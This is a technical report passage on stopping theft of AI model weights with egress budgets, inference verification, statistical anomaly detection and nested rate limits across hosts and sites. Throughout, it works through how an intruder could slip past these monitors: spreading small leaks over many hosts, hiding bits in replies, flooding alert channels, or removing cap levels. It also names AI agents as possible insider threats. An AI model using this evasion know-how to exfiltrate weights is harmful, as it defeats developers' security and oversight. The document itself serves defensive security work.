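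Verification and the budget work better against different kinds of theft. Verification finds cheating after the fact. If 1 percent of replies carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one, but an attacker in a hurry may not care about being detected later. Until staff react, only the budget limits the loss. If they take six hours, 540 GB would leave at 200 Mbit/s, the example's limit for plain text. That is over a quarter of the model. With a budget of 65 GB a day for coded replies, the loss would be 16 GB, or less than 1 percent of the model. The developer could also hold replies back until they pass the check, but this would slow the service.

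The ceiling depends on several assumptions about trust:

- The verification server runs honest code, although it needs the same weights as the hosts. If it starts from the same software image, one break-in could defeat both. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a separate system, perhaps with almost no network connection, or an older version of the code from before the intrusion.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them later.
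- The attacker can't predict or influence which replies the server will check.
- The attacker can't choose the seeds. Otherwise a host could try many seeds and send whichever honest-looking reply happened to encode the right bits. Customers couldn't choose seeds either.
- Nothing leaks through other channels, such as the timing of messages or the verification server itself.

A sixth condition is that the prompts are ordinary. The 0.5 percent was measured on such prompts, but an attacker with customer accounts can choose unusual ones. A prompt that gives two or more tokens nearly equal probability would create more positions where rounding can change which token is chosen, and the attacker could hide data at each of them. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much this could raise the figure. They also did not test a model of frontier size, or speculative decoding, a common way of speeding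 up generation that can make more tokens acceptable. The 0.5 percent is therefore good evidence that *f* can be small, but a developer would have to measure *f* again on the actual system with hostile prompts.

### Dividing the budget by type of traffic

Other data has to leave besides replies. Engineers log in remotely, machines report faults and temperatures, and security systems send alerts. Greenblatt expected such traffic to be tiny in total. It is easily tiny compared with 1.38 TB of plain text, but not compared with 43 GB of coded replies. If each of the 800 hosts sent out 1,000 bytes of measurements a second, they would produce 69 GB a day, more than all the coded replies. The developer would have to process the measurements inside the boundary and let out only summaries.

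Ordinary companies send far more data than this. *Challenges implementing egress controls in a large AWS environment* (Aumann, 2025), a summary of a talk by Greg Aumann, a security engineer at the payments company Block, reports that Block sent out about 25 TB a day from nearly 200 separate private networks in six regions of Amazon's cloud. That is more than 12 copies of the example model every day. Block's controls relied on lists of approved destinations rather than a budget, and Aumann described several ways around them, including hiding data in the look-ups that translate website names into addresses. Block is not an AI developer, but the figure suggests that a company-wide budget would be useless for protecting weights, so the budget has to be limited to a small area around the model.

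Within that area, the developer can give each type of traffic its own cap. An invented division for the example might look like this:

| Type of traffic | Normal volume a day | Cap a day | Time to send 2 TB through it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded replies | 43 GB | 65 GB | 31 days |
| Logs and alerts | 1 GB | 2 GB | 2.7 years |
| Measurements | 1 GB | 2 GB | 2.7 years |
| Engineers' sessions | 0.2 GB | 0.5 GB | 11 years |
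| Total | 45.2 GB | 69.5 GB | 29 days |

The caps add up to the total, so no type of traffic can use up another's share. The limiter should identify each type by the physical port or collecting server it comes from, not by labels that a compromised host could fake.

The three small categories make up under 7 percent of the budget but nearly half of what an attacker could use. A verification server can check replies by running them again, but it can't do that with an error log or an encrypted login session, so *f* may be close to 1 for both. With verified replies at their cap, an attacker could use about 5.6 GB of the 65 GB a day. The other three categories would add up to 4.5 GB. Using all four, an attacker could steal the model in 198 days.

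Much of the remedy is routine work on the logs. Machines can report faults as numbers from a fixed list instead of free text, and they can round measurements and send them once a minute. Each change removes bytes that nobody could have verified, and an hour of this work may delay a thief longer than another improvement in coding.

### When the budget runs out

A thief can use any spare budget to send out weights, so the developer will want to set the total close to what customers need. Customers will then sometimes hit the limit, and what they notice will depend on the kind of limit.

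The 65 GB daily cap on replies is equivalent to a steady 6 Mbit/s, compared with normal traffic of 4 Mbit/s. If the developer enforces it as a rate, with a shallow token bucket, and demand doubles to 8 Mbit/s for an hour, replies pile up at 2 Mbit/s. By the end of the hour, 900 MB are waiting, and a new reply takes 20 minutes to get through. The queue needs another hour to clear. A daily quota would cause no delay during the same busy hour, but if demand stayed at double all day, the quota would run out by six in the evening and nobody would get a reply until midnight. A thief could also take 130 GB around midnight by using one day's quota just before it and the next day's just after, which is close to the size of a heavily compressed copy of the weights.

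Long queues also waste computing power, since the model has already written the replies that are waiting. To waste less, the service can act before generation starts by refusing new requests, shortening the maximum reply, or passing simple questions to a model outside the boundary. It could also switch to brief rewrites when the budget runs low, which would cut the volume by about 40 percent compared with coding at 1 bit. Customers would get shorter answers for a few hours, which most would probably prefer to getting none.

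Without further rules, whoever sends the most requests gets most of the budget, so a single customer running thousands of agents could leave everyone else waiting. The usual solution is to guarantee each customer a share and lend any unused part to other customers. The developer should measure these shares in coded bits, because two replies of the same length can use very different amounts of the budget.

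An attacker could exploit this difference to bring the service down. For example, a customer could ask for the products of very long numbers, which the strong model may be able to calculate but the weaker one can only guess. A token of three unpredictable digits takes about 10 bits to encode, ten times the average. Fewer than 6 percent of the cluster's tokens would have to be of this kind to use up all the headroom between 43 and 65 GB. The attacker needs only accounts and money, not access to the hosts, and would pay the same price per token as everyone else. Charging by coded bits, or capping them per account, removes the advantage.

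An intruder on the hosts can exhaust the budget more directly by sending junk data. This is crude sabotage, but it may also help with theft if it pushes staff into raising the cap. Flooding a small category of traffic can help the intruder even more. If alerts share 2 GB a day with ordinary logs, a compromised host can use up that allowance with harmless error messages, then start copying out weights while the cap delays the alerts. Security alerts therefore need a reserved share of the budget that no ordinary host can use, and so do the sessions engineers would use to shut the intruder out.

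## Telling a small excess on many hosts from normal variation

When a cap serves as an alarm, staff investigate any traffic that exceeds it. The cap has to be high enough to allow for ordinary busy days, so a patient attacker can steal data slowly without exceeding it.

Suppose replies leave the example cluster as plain text, and each host's daily output varies around its usual 1.73 GB with a standard deviation of 10 percent, or 173 MB. An attacker who controls all 800 hosts adds 50 MB a day to each host's output. That is only 0.3 standard deviations per host, but across all the hosts it comes to 40 GB a day, enough to steal the 2 TB model in 50 days.

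### A line for each host, or one for the total

Suppose the staff will accept one false alarm every 100 days. The 800 hosts produce 80,000 daily readings in that time, so each host's alarm threshold has to be high enough that only one normal reading in 80,000 exceeds it. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 4.2 standard deviations, or 730 MB, above the usual output. If the theft adds 50 MB to every host's daily output, a reading from one of the 800 hosts exceeds the threshold about once a month. Staff would probably get one or two alarms during the whole theft, each from a host that looked normal again the next day.

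Adding up traffic across the hosts works much better here. If the hosts vary independently, most of their variation cancels out, and the standard deviation of the total is 173 MB × √800, or 4.9 GB. A threshold with the same false-alarm rate is 11.4 GB above the usual total. The attacker's 40 GB is 8 standard deviations, so it triggers the alarm on the first day.

For a single compromised host, the per-host threshold is tighter than the threshold on total traffic. An extra 730 MB would put the host over its own threshold, but it would have to send an extra 11.4 GB, more than six times its normal output, to put the total over. If the attacker spreads the theft evenly, the per-host threshold is tighter up to about 16 hosts, and the threshold on the total is tighter beyond that.

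### Between few hosts and many

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied this problem in a standard setting, the *normal-means model*. Each of *n* readings comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 if nothing is wrong, but *k* of the readings may have a mean of μ instead. A host's daily volume fits the model once staff subtract the usual volume and divide by 173 MB. The two kinds of alarm then work under different conditions:

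- **The total** is higher than usual by *k*·μ/√*n* standard deviations, so this figure has to be well above 2.
- **The highest single reading** gives the attack away if μ is larger than about √(2 ln *n*) − √(2 ln *k*). The first term is roughly the highest of *n* normal readings, and the second is how far chance lifts the highest of the *k* shifted ones.

Donoho and Jin prove that, for a very large number of readings *n*, no test does better than checking the highest reading when fewer than about *n*^¼ readings have shifted, which is five hosts out of 800. Adding up the readings fails to detect moderate shifts in fewer than about √*n* of them, or 28 hosts. When between five and 28 hosts have shifted, a third method, *higher criticism*, does better than either.

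The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed scoring the whole set of tests by how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce:

HC(α) = √n × (share of tests significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

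Tukey suggested treating a score of 2 or more as significant. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at many significance levels α and use the highest one, so nobody has to guess in advance how many readings have shifted or by how much.

Suppose the attacker adds 400 MB a day to each of 20 hosts. A host's 1 percent threshold is 402 MB above its usual output. About 8 of the 800 hosts exceed their thresholds on a normal day and about 18 do during the theft, which gives a score of 3.4. The table compares the two earlier alarms with a simple alarm that goes off when 16 or more hosts exceed their 1 percent thresholds. All three alarms give about one false alarm every 100 days.

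| Attack | Time to steal 2 TB | Daily chance of an alarm: any host over 730 MB | 16 hosts over 402 MB | Total over 11.4 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 host, 1 GB extra a day | 5.5 years | 94% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 hosts, 400 MB extra each | 250 days | 44% | 73% | 24% |
| 800 hosts, 50 MB extra each | 50 days | 3% | 61% | nearly 100% |

Of the three methods, counting the hosts over a moderate line does best in the middle row and reasonably well in the last. It also works against an attacker who uses a different 20 hosts every day, because the daily count stays near 18 even though no host stands out over time. Donoho and Jin give a similar example of a hidden radio signal that slightly raises the power on a few frequencies and keeps changing which ones.

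They found that, for weak shifts, the best place to set the line is 2μ rather than μ. Few readings of either kind get that far, but the shifted ones are much more common among those that do. The most extreme readings can cause false alarms, so they recommend a version of the score that ignores any reading so extreme that chance would produce it less than once in *n* readings.

The theory is less reliable for a cluster of ordinary size. In one case that it classifies as detectable, 1,000 readings out of a million had shifted by about 1.2 standard deviations. The expected score was 1.64, below the alarm threshold of 2.29. Even in the corresponding case with ten billion readings, the score was slightly too low to raise an alarm. With 800 hosts, a developer should find the thresholds by simulation, not from the formulas.

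### Adding up evidence over several days

All these alarms judge one day at a time, but a theft that takes weeks leaves evidence every day. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, combine the evidence across both streams and time. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Pick a possible starting day for the change. For each stream, add up the standardised readings since then and divide by the square root of their number. Call the result *U*, and count it as zero if it is negative.
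2. Convert *U* into log(1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(*U*²/2)), where p₀ is a guess at the share of streams that have changed. This is close to zero for an unremarkable stream and large for a suspicious one, so it keeps most of the noise from unaffected streams out of the sum.
3. Add up the results for all streams.
4. Repeat this for every possible starting day, and raise an alarm if the highest sum exceeds a threshold.

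Xie and Siegmund simulated 100 streams, with thresholds that gave a false alarm about once in 5,000 rounds of readings. This is how many rounds passed, on average, before each method detected a shift of one standard deviation:

| Share of streams that changed | Highest single stream | Combined, p₀ = 10% | Combined, p₀ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.5 | 31.6 | 52.3 |
| 3% | 18.1 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
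| 10% | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 9.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Guessing that 10 percent of streams have changed works well in almost every case and is clearly slower only when a single stream has changed. Xie and Siegmund also tried running two versions side by side on 400 streams, with guesses of 2 and 33 percent. When 160 streams shifted by only 0.2 standard deviations, the pair needed 12.3 rounds on average to detect the change, compared with 14.4 for the single version with a 10 percent guess. When one stream shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the pair needed 17.8 rounds instead of 23.3.

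An attacker would want to use many hosts because, in their analysis, the evidence grows each day in proportion to the sum of the squared shifts. Taking a total of 40 GB a day from 80 hosts shifts each one by 2.9 standard deviations, and the squares add up to 668. Taking the same total from 800 hosts gives 67. Using ten times as many hosts leaves a tenth of the evidence, though that is still plenty in this example.

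### When demand moves every host

That last result depends on the hosts varying independently. Xie and Siegmund assume this, as do Donoho and Jin in their main model. Hosts that serve the same customers don't vary independently, because a product launch, a public holiday or an outage at a competitor changes the traffic on all of them at once. These shared changes don't cancel out when staff add up traffic across the hosts.

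If changes in demand move traffic across the whole fleet by 5 percent from day to day, the standard deviation of the daily total is 69 GB instead of 4.9 GB, and the attacker's 40 GB is only 0.6 standard deviations. An alarm threshold that gives one false alarm per 100 days has to be 161 GB above the usual total, and the chance of crossing it on any day of the theft is about 4 percent. Staff might get two alarms in the 50 days, but both would look like the result of busy days, so the theft would be complete before anyone had a good reason to suspect it.

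Growth in demand makes it hard to detect the theft by averaging traffic over longer periods. If each day's demand were independent of the last and the long-run average never changed, a 27-day average would reveal the theft at three standard deviations. But the attacker adds only 2.9 percent to the cluster's traffic, and a service growing sevenfold in a year, as Google's products did, adds that much in under six days. If the developer keeps updating the baseline to follow growth, the baseline will also absorb the theft.

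Comparing hosts with one another removes the effect of shared demand, provided the attacker controls only some of them. Suppose the developer has divided the cluster into four groups with separate software images, and the attacker has compromised one group of 200 hosts. The average host in that group sends 50 MB more than the average host elsewhere. This difference is 3.5 times its standard deviation, however busy the day is. If the attacker controls all 800 hosts, no uncompromised hosts remain for comparison. Statisticians have adapted higher criticism to readings that vary together, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) lists several papers on this. But no statistical method can distinguish an equal rise on every host from a rise in demand using byte counts alone.

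### Comparing bytes with requests and bills

The developer needs a second record that rises with demand but not with theft, and could use the number of requests customers make or the tokens they pay for. If customers bought 5 percent more text today, 5 percent more bytes should have left the cluster. Staff can then watch the difference between expected and actual bytes instead of the total.

Suppose headers, resent messages and abandoned replies make this difference vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of the traffic, or 6.9 GB a day. The attacker's 40 GB is then 5.8 standard deviations, and the theft is visible on the first day again. A theft that began before the developer started measuring is part of the normal total, but it still appears in this comparison as bytes that nobody bought.

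Billing records can overstate expected egress because they may include thinking tokens that never leave the protected area. If staff count those tokens as expected output, an attacker can send out a similar amount of stolen data without exceeding the expected total. The number of bytes per token also varies with the language and how much of the output is code, so recording the bytes delivered to each customer is better than multiplying tokens by an average.

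The second record must also come from systems the attacker doesn't control. If the hosts report how many tokens they generated, a compromised host can report 3 percent more. Customers would then pay for the stolen bytes, but few would notice a 3 percent increase in their bills. In Redwood Research's layout, the outer data centre could keep this record.

The one-in-one-out rule in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* helps distinguish a small excess from normal variation by tying every outgoing message to a request. To send extra data, the attacker then has to make the replies longer or make more requests.

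Stolen data added to ordinary replies is hard to notice from their length. At 500 tokens a reply, each host sends 864,000 replies a day, so 50 MB of stolen data a day adds just 14 tokens to each. But nearly all of those replies go to real customers, who would see the additions, rather than to the attacker. To receive 40 GB a day through their own accounts, the attacker would need 20 million 500-token replies a day, about seven times the peak of the Alibaba campaign.

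Some thefts pass all these checks:

- **Replies the attacker pays for.** Each one has a request, a bill and a delivery record. The 2 TB model takes up as much space as 500 billion tokens of text, which would cost $5 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. A thief who compresses the weights first pays much less.
- **Data inside replies of normal length.** An attacker who changes the words of an answer without making it longer adds no bytes at all. Only a check on the content, such as Rinberg and colleagues' verification scheme, can limit this.
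- **Traffic that no customer requested.** Logs, backups and engineers' sessions have no bill to compare them with.
- **Leaks smaller than the error.** An attacker who adds 7 GB a day stays within one standard deviation of the difference and needs about 290 days.

### Destinations that are large only in total

Stolen data also has to go somewhere, so staff can total traffic by destination as well as by host. This is simple if one gateway handles all the traffic. With many limiters, each may record only a little traffic to an address that receives a great deal overall. Network researchers call such an address a *global iceberg*. They usually apply the term to targets of junk-request floods, which attackers spread over many routes so that no single router carries enough traffic to look suspicious.

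If each limiter reports only its largest destinations, the reports might miss a carefully split flow. Huang, Lall and colleagues (2010), in *Uncovering Global Icebergs in Distributed Streams*, show how low the reporting threshold has to be. Suppose staff want to find every address that receives at least 1 percent of all traffic, and each limiter reports any address that receives more than 0.5 percent of its own traffic. For any one address, the unreported traffic can't exceed 0.5 percent of the total, so the reports include at least half of the traffic to each address staff are looking for, however the attacker has split it.

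That argument depends on exact local counts. Routers usually have too little fast memory for a counter per address, so they keep compact estimates that are accurate only for large flows. Huang and colleagues therefore add a uniform random sample of packets at every monitor, which gives each packet the same chance of being sampled whatever its route. In the example cluster, sampling one reply in 1,000 would give about 100 samples from an account that received 100,000 replies in a day, whether they came from one host or all 800.

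Anceaume, Busnel and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Global Icebergs in Distributed Streams*, reduce the reporting further. An address that receives 3 percent of all traffic must receive at least 3 percent at one or more of the limiters, since otherwise its overall share would be lower. Each node therefore tracks only the items above the target share in its own stream. It holds them in small buffers and sends a buffer's contents to a coordinator when the buffer fills up or gets too old. The coordinator then collects counts from all the other nodes. In tests on a cluster of small computers, the method found every item whose overall share exceeded the target, and the messages came to less than 1.2 percent of the data the nodes received. For the example cluster, that would be up to 17 GB a day, which is trivial on the internal network but would be a large addition to a tight egress budget,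 so the coordinator belongs inside the boundary.

None of this helps if the attacker also splits the data among many receiving accounts. If 40 GB a day is spread evenly over 20,000 accounts, each receives 2 MB. That is about 70 times what Brown and colleagues assume for an average user, but only about a millionth of the cluster's traffic. Staff would have to find something the accounts share, such as a payment method or a reseller, and add up the traffic of all the accounts that share it.

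### What it costs to keep the count

The related field of *distributed functional monitoring* studies how few messages a group of sites needs to keep a total up to date. In *Algorithms for distributed functional monitoring*, Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi (2011) require a coordinator to raise an alarm once the total reaches a threshold τ, but not while it is below (1 − ε)τ, where ε is the tolerance. Between those two values, either answer is acceptable.

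*Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012), a set of slides, begins with a simple way to detect when the combined count across *k* sites reaches τ. If the total has reached τ, at least one site must have reached τ/*k*, so each site sends nothing until its own count reaches τ/*k*. The coordinator then collects all the counts, subtracts their sum from τ and divides the remainder among the sites in the same way.

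With 800 hosts and an alarm at 1,500 GB a day, a host sends the first message when it reaches 1.9 GB. If traffic is even, the total is nearly at the threshold by then and few rounds remain. The worst case is a single busy host, because each round then uses up only 1/800 of the amount left before the alarm. With traffic counted in megabytes, this case takes about 6,000 rounds and nearly 5 million reports. An improved protocol waits for more messages before it collects the counts, and finishes in about 11 rounds with tens of thousands of messages.

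Randomised methods can save more, by a factor that grows with √*k*, or about 28 for 800 hosts. *Lₚ Sampling in Distributed Data Streams with Applications to Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the classic version, in which a site sends its count with a fixed probability each time a new item arrives. Xiong, Zhu and Huang (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Distributed Count Tracking via Partial Differential Privacy*, point out that existing randomised methods assumed an adversary who fixes all the traffic in advance. But an intruder who can watch the reports could time the theft around them. Xiong and colleagues designed a randomised method that withstands this without extra communication, and they note that methods without randomness were never vulnerable.

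The developer doesn't need these data-saving methods to track one total over 800 hosts. If every limiter reports its exact count once a minute in a 50-byte message, the reports come to 58 MB a day. The methods become useful when staff want separate counts for millions of accounts or addresses.

### Choosing what to add up

Staff can add up traffic by host, software image, account, destination or hour, but an attacker who knows which grouping they use can spread the theft so that those totals don't reveal it. Rinberg and colleagues had the same problem with their suspicion scores for individual tokens. An attacker might use every token sent to one customer, only the first token of replies to many customers, or everything that one accelerator produces. They conclude that there is "no universally correct aggregation rule" and leave each developer's security team to choose the rule and the period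 over which evidence accumulates.

Averaging a score over all tokens involves a guess about where the attacker hides the data. If the stolen data is only in the first token of every 500-token reply, it affects 0.2 percent of the tokens, so the average score barely changes and the 90th percentile may not change at all. A separate average for first tokens would reveal the theft at once, but the defender would have to think of calculating it.

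Adding tests makes each one only slightly less sensitive. If the developer runs ten tests and still wants only one false alarm every 100 days in total, each test can give one every 1,000 days, which raises its threshold from 2.3 standard deviations to 3.1. With independent hosts, the alarm on the total would go off at 15 GB above normal instead of 11.4 GB, and with a hundred tests it would go off at 18 GB. A developer can therefore watch dozens of groupings at once, though no list will include every way of dividing 800 hosts and millions of accounts.

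Privacy rules may limit how long evidence can accumulate. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting each customer's suspicious tokens under a pseudonym that changes at short intervals, so that staff examine an identifiable account only when its count is high. A slow theft through one account would then be split among many pseudonyms, each with a small count. Longer intervals would make such a theft easier to detect but would reduce other customers' privacy.

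## Combining limits across hosts, sites and time

So far, all 800 hosts have been at one site. Large services usually run at several sites, often with different cloud providers, and each site that serves the model needs at least one full copy of the weights. Suppose the developer splits the example cluster across five sites, each with 160 hosts, or 20 replicas. Replies leave in coded form at 1 bit per token, so the whole service still sends 43 GB a day. If the developer applies the old cap of 43 GB a day to each site separately, an attacker with enough hosts at all five can send 216 GB a day and complete the theft in about 9 days instead of 46.

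This is the per-host problem again, one level up. No site exceeds its cap, and the staff at each see only a fifth of the theft. To get the 46 days back, the five sites need one shared total. (This works because the service hasn't grown. If each site really had 43 GB of replies to send every day, the total would have to be 216 GB, and theft would take 9 days with or without it.)

Published guidance mostly covers limits at single sites. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* caps what leaves each Weight Enclave and allows several enclaves at different facilities, but doesn't cap their combined output. If one enclave's limit made theft take a year, five enclaves with the same limit could send the model out in 73 days. The standard bans direct links between enclaves, but each can send its capped output into the wider SL5 Network, where an intruder could collect pieces from all five. The intruder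 would still have to get them out of that network, which has no outside connections. Under the standard, developers should choose limits according to model size and the expected attackers. A careful developer could divide the limit by the number of enclaves, but the standard doesn't require it.

Guo and Tomlinson (2026) discuss rate limits in one sentence of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the US standards agency NIST. They write that gateways for incoming and outgoing data at some high-security AI data centres "can be rate-limited", but they don't suggest a rate or period, or mention a total across sites.

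Combining limits is harder across cloud providers because each sees only its own traffic. In 2025 Anthropic required partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls, such as audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access. Its list doesn't mention bandwidth limits, though the list may not be complete. In the simplest scheme, the developer gives each of the five sites a fixed allowance of 13 GB a day, for a total of 65 GB, and the providers don't need to communicate. Sites can also trade unused allowance, as limiters within one site can. A site that only stores a backup copy serves no customers, so its allowance can be close to zero.

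### A nested design

The table gives caps for each host, each site and all sites together. It covers replies only and assumes the developer retires the model after 180 days.

| | Normal output a day | Burst | Daily cap | Lifetime cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 54 MB | 1 MB | 160 MB | 12 GB |
| One site | 8.6 GB | 20 MB | 17 GB | 1.8 TB |
| All five sites | 43 GB | 50 MB | 65 GB | 8.5 TB |

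The burst is the depth of a token bucket, and the daily cap sets its refill rate, so no quota resets at midnight.

Surges on different hosts mostly cancel out, so a larger group needs less headroom relative to its normal output. A host may send up to three times its normal output, a site twice and the whole service one and a half times. Each cap is therefore smaller than the sum of the caps below it. The host caps add up to 128 GB a day, the site caps add up to 85 GB, and the cap for the whole service is 65 GB. A service cap above 85 GB would have no effect, because the site caps already limit the total to that amount.

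The host cap prevents an intruder on a single machine from using all the service's spare capacity. The site cap limits an intruder with access to only one provider, and it still works if the sites lose contact and the shared total fails. The shared total is the tightest of the three limits against an intruder on every machine.

The caps for different periods also complement one another. The burst cap allows at most 2.8 GB to leave in any hour, whereas with only a daily quota, all 65 GB could leave in under a minute over a 10 Gbit/s link. The daily cap limits the loss when staff are slow to react. If a theft starts on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday evening, 195 GB can leave, just under RAND's effective size of a tenth of the model.

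The lifetime cap works against a patient thief who doesn't alter customers' replies, so that nobody complains. The daily cap alone would let such a thief take 22 GB a day, enough to get the whole model in 92 days, but the lifetime cap allows only 0.7 TB over the full 180 days, about a third of the model. It can be this tight because busy and quiet days average out over six months, provided the developer has forecast demand correctly.

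A third of the model is still far too much to let out, because it is several times the size of a copy compressed to 125 GB. Only the lifetime caps on hosts are low enough to rule out the theft of a compressed copy, and only when the attacker has ten hosts or fewer and so can never send more than 120 GB in total.

### How the buckets nest

A limiter checks every packet against three token buckets, one each for the host, the site and the whole service. If all three hold enough permits, the packet leaves and the limiter removes permits from each. Otherwise the packet waits. The limiter checks the three lifetime budgets in the same way.

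Let *H(t)*, *S(t)* and *A(t)* be the most that one host, one site and all sites may send in time *t*. If an attacker controls *kₛ* hosts at site *s*, the most that can leave from them is

min( A(t), sum over all sites s of min( S(t), kₛ·H(t) ) ).

With 60 hosts at each of the five sites, the host caps allow 9.6 GB a day per site, which is below the site cap. Across all five sites they allow 48 GB a day, which is below the total cap, so only the host caps slow this attacker.

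Linux has a standard tool for nesting buckets, the *hierarchical token bucket* (HTB). Its manual page, Devera's *tc-htb(8)* (2002), describes a tree of traffic classes, each with a guaranteed rate and a ceiling. A class can always send at up to its guaranteed rate, and it can borrow from its parent class to go up to its ceiling if the parent has bandwidth to spare. In the example, each host could have a guarantee of 54 MB a day and a ceiling of 160 MB a day. The guarantees add up to 43 GB, so 22 GB of the total remains for busy hosts to borrow.

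HTB is designed to share a link among its users, and two of its features are risky when it is used as a security cap. If the guaranteed rates add up to more than the parent's ceiling, HTB still provides them, and total traffic exceeds the ceiling. Setting a default class for unclassified packets is also optional, and without one Linux sends those packets uncapped. The manual gives little help with the details of borrowing because its section on the link-sharing algorithm contains only a "FIXME" placeholder.

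HTB also runs on a single machine, so if one gateway holds all three sets of buckets, an attacker who breaks into it can disable them all. The developer should therefore put the host buckets on the switch ports and the site bucket on the gateway, and follow the gateway with a link that physically can't exceed 10 Mbit/s. The link can carry 108 GB a day, well above the site cap, so it matters only if the gateway fails to enforce that cap.

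### Five break-ins

The next table shows the shortest time in which 2 TB could leave under the daily caps, for the nested design and for designs with only one level of caps. All the designs include the 10 Mbit/s links.

| What the attacker has | Host caps only | Site caps only | Shared total only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 34 years | 118 days | 31 days | 34 years |
| 300 hosts, evenly spread | 42 days | 24 days | 31 days | 42 days |
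| All 800 hosts | 16 days | 24 days | 31 days | 31 days |
| One site's gateway and its 160 hosts | 78 days | 19 days | 19 days | 78 days |
| All 800 hosts and an administrator who removes one level of caps | 3.7 days | 3.7 days | 3.7 days | 24 days |

With one host, the lifetime cap ends the theft long before the 34 years are up. The host reaches the 12 GB cap within 75 days, after sending 0.6 percent of the model.

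If 300 hosts are all at two sites, the site caps limit them to 34 GB a day, and the theft takes 59 days instead of 42.

An attacker who controls the whole fleet is limited only by the shared egress budget. Copying the full model in 31 days would use the entire budget, so customers would get no replies and staff would notice within minutes. But at that rate, the attacker could take a tenth of the model in three days, or a 125 GB copy in two.

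**A compromised gateway** doesn't hold the weights, so the attacker also needs hosts to send them. Guo and Tomlinson call the gateway that handles AI requests a critical chokepoint and list authentication and security configuration among its main weaknesses. In the nested design, the switch-port caps still apply, but the attacker can use the gateway to send the other sites false totals of how much data has left. If the attacker also controls all 800 hosts, they can send 26 GB a day uncounted from this site and the full 65 GB a day from the others, which shortens the theft from 31 days to 22.

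An administrator does the most damage by removing the shared total. The site caps still apply, but the theft then takes only 24 days. Removing just the per-host limits or just the site caps doesn't help an attacker who already controls the whole fleet. If one person can remove all three, only the capacity of the physical links limits the attacker, who can then copy out the model in 3.7 days. Different people should therefore control each level, with the strictest rules for changing the shared total.

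### Who may raise a limit

Someone has to be able to raise the caps, because forecasts can be wrong. If usage grew by 2 percent a week, the service would reach its lifetime cap about three weeks early.

Anthropic's rules for access to model weights would also suit changes to a cap. An employee who wants access has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request. The permission then expires automatically. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, each developer decides which actions need two people's approval. For operations on the weights, one of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Raising an egress cap deserves the same treatment, although it is not strictly an operation on the weights.

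Guo and Tomlinson want a person to give final approval for critical actions in an AI data centre, and they list AI agents as possible insider threats. An agent that manages the network could request a higher cap, but it shouldn't be one of the two approvers.

One person should be able to lower a cap immediately. A raise could take effect after a day, so that others have time to object. In an emergency, the two approvers could release a small reserve at once, perhaps 5 GB. The physical links need no such rules, because nobody can speed them up remotely. In a facility that follows the SL5 standard, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, so nobody could swap a cable alone.

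Requests to raise a cap will tend to succeed, because customers complain within minutes when a cap blocks them, while nobody notices a cap that is too high. It would help if every request had to include how many days sooner a thief could finish copying the weights. Adding 10 percent to the total cap, for example, shortens the theft from 31 days to 28.

Exceptions that each seem small can add up over time. If the developer raises the caps at all three levels by 10 percent once a month without ever lowering them, they nearly double in seven months, and the theft time falls to 16 days. Exceptions also add up across people, as caps do across hosts. If five site managers may each add 10 GB a day to their own site's cap and to the total, together they can raise the total by 50 GB a day. The theft then takes 17 days, although nobody approved a raise of that size. The exceptions therefore need a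 shared limit on their combined size.

Exempting a connection altogether is worse, because one uncapped 100 Mbit/s link could carry the model out in under two days. Authorised bulk transfers are also exceptions. Sending a copy of the model to a new site would use up a month's total budget, so the copy should go on an encrypted disk instead.

Control SC-7(4) in NIST's catalogue of security controls requires an organisation to record the business need for each exception to its traffic rules and how long the need will last. The organisation must also review the exceptions regularly and remove those it no longer needs. The 2026 text is reprinted in *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, published by FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps, but it didn't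 say whether any of them concerned bandwidth.

### Testing the caps

NIST's control SC-7(10) calls for exfiltration tests, but FedRAMP includes it only in Class D, the class with the most controls.

The obvious test is to send random data from one host as fast as possible and see how much arrives. This checks only the host cap. All 800 hosts could pass one after another while the shared total wasn't working at all. To test the total, staff have to flood it from every host at every site at the same time. Starting with full buckets, ten minutes of flooding would give one of these results:

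| What is working | Data that leaves in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| All three levels | 0.5 GB |
| Host and site caps, but not the shared total | 0.7 GB |
| Host caps only | 1.7 GB |

The test delays replies to customers, so staff should run it at a quiet hour. All the providers have to take part, because a tester with access to only one can't tell the first result from the second.

Staff should also test what happens when parts fail. Control SC-7(18) requires a system to stay secure when a boundary device fails, so cutting power to a limiter should stop the traffic through it. After a restart, the lifetime count should continue from its previous value. If the sites lose contact, their combined output should still stay within 65 GB a day. Testers can also request a higher cap with only one approver and check whether the system refuses.

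The developer can use the theft times to decide how often to test the limits. If the shared total fails unnoticed, an attacker who controls the whole fleet needs 24 days to send out the model, so a test every three weeks would find the fault before the theft was complete. With a test every three months, the attacker could have time to send out the model three times. If the caps at all three levels fail together, the theft takes only 3.7 days, so the developer would need a short automatic test every day or two to find the fault in time.
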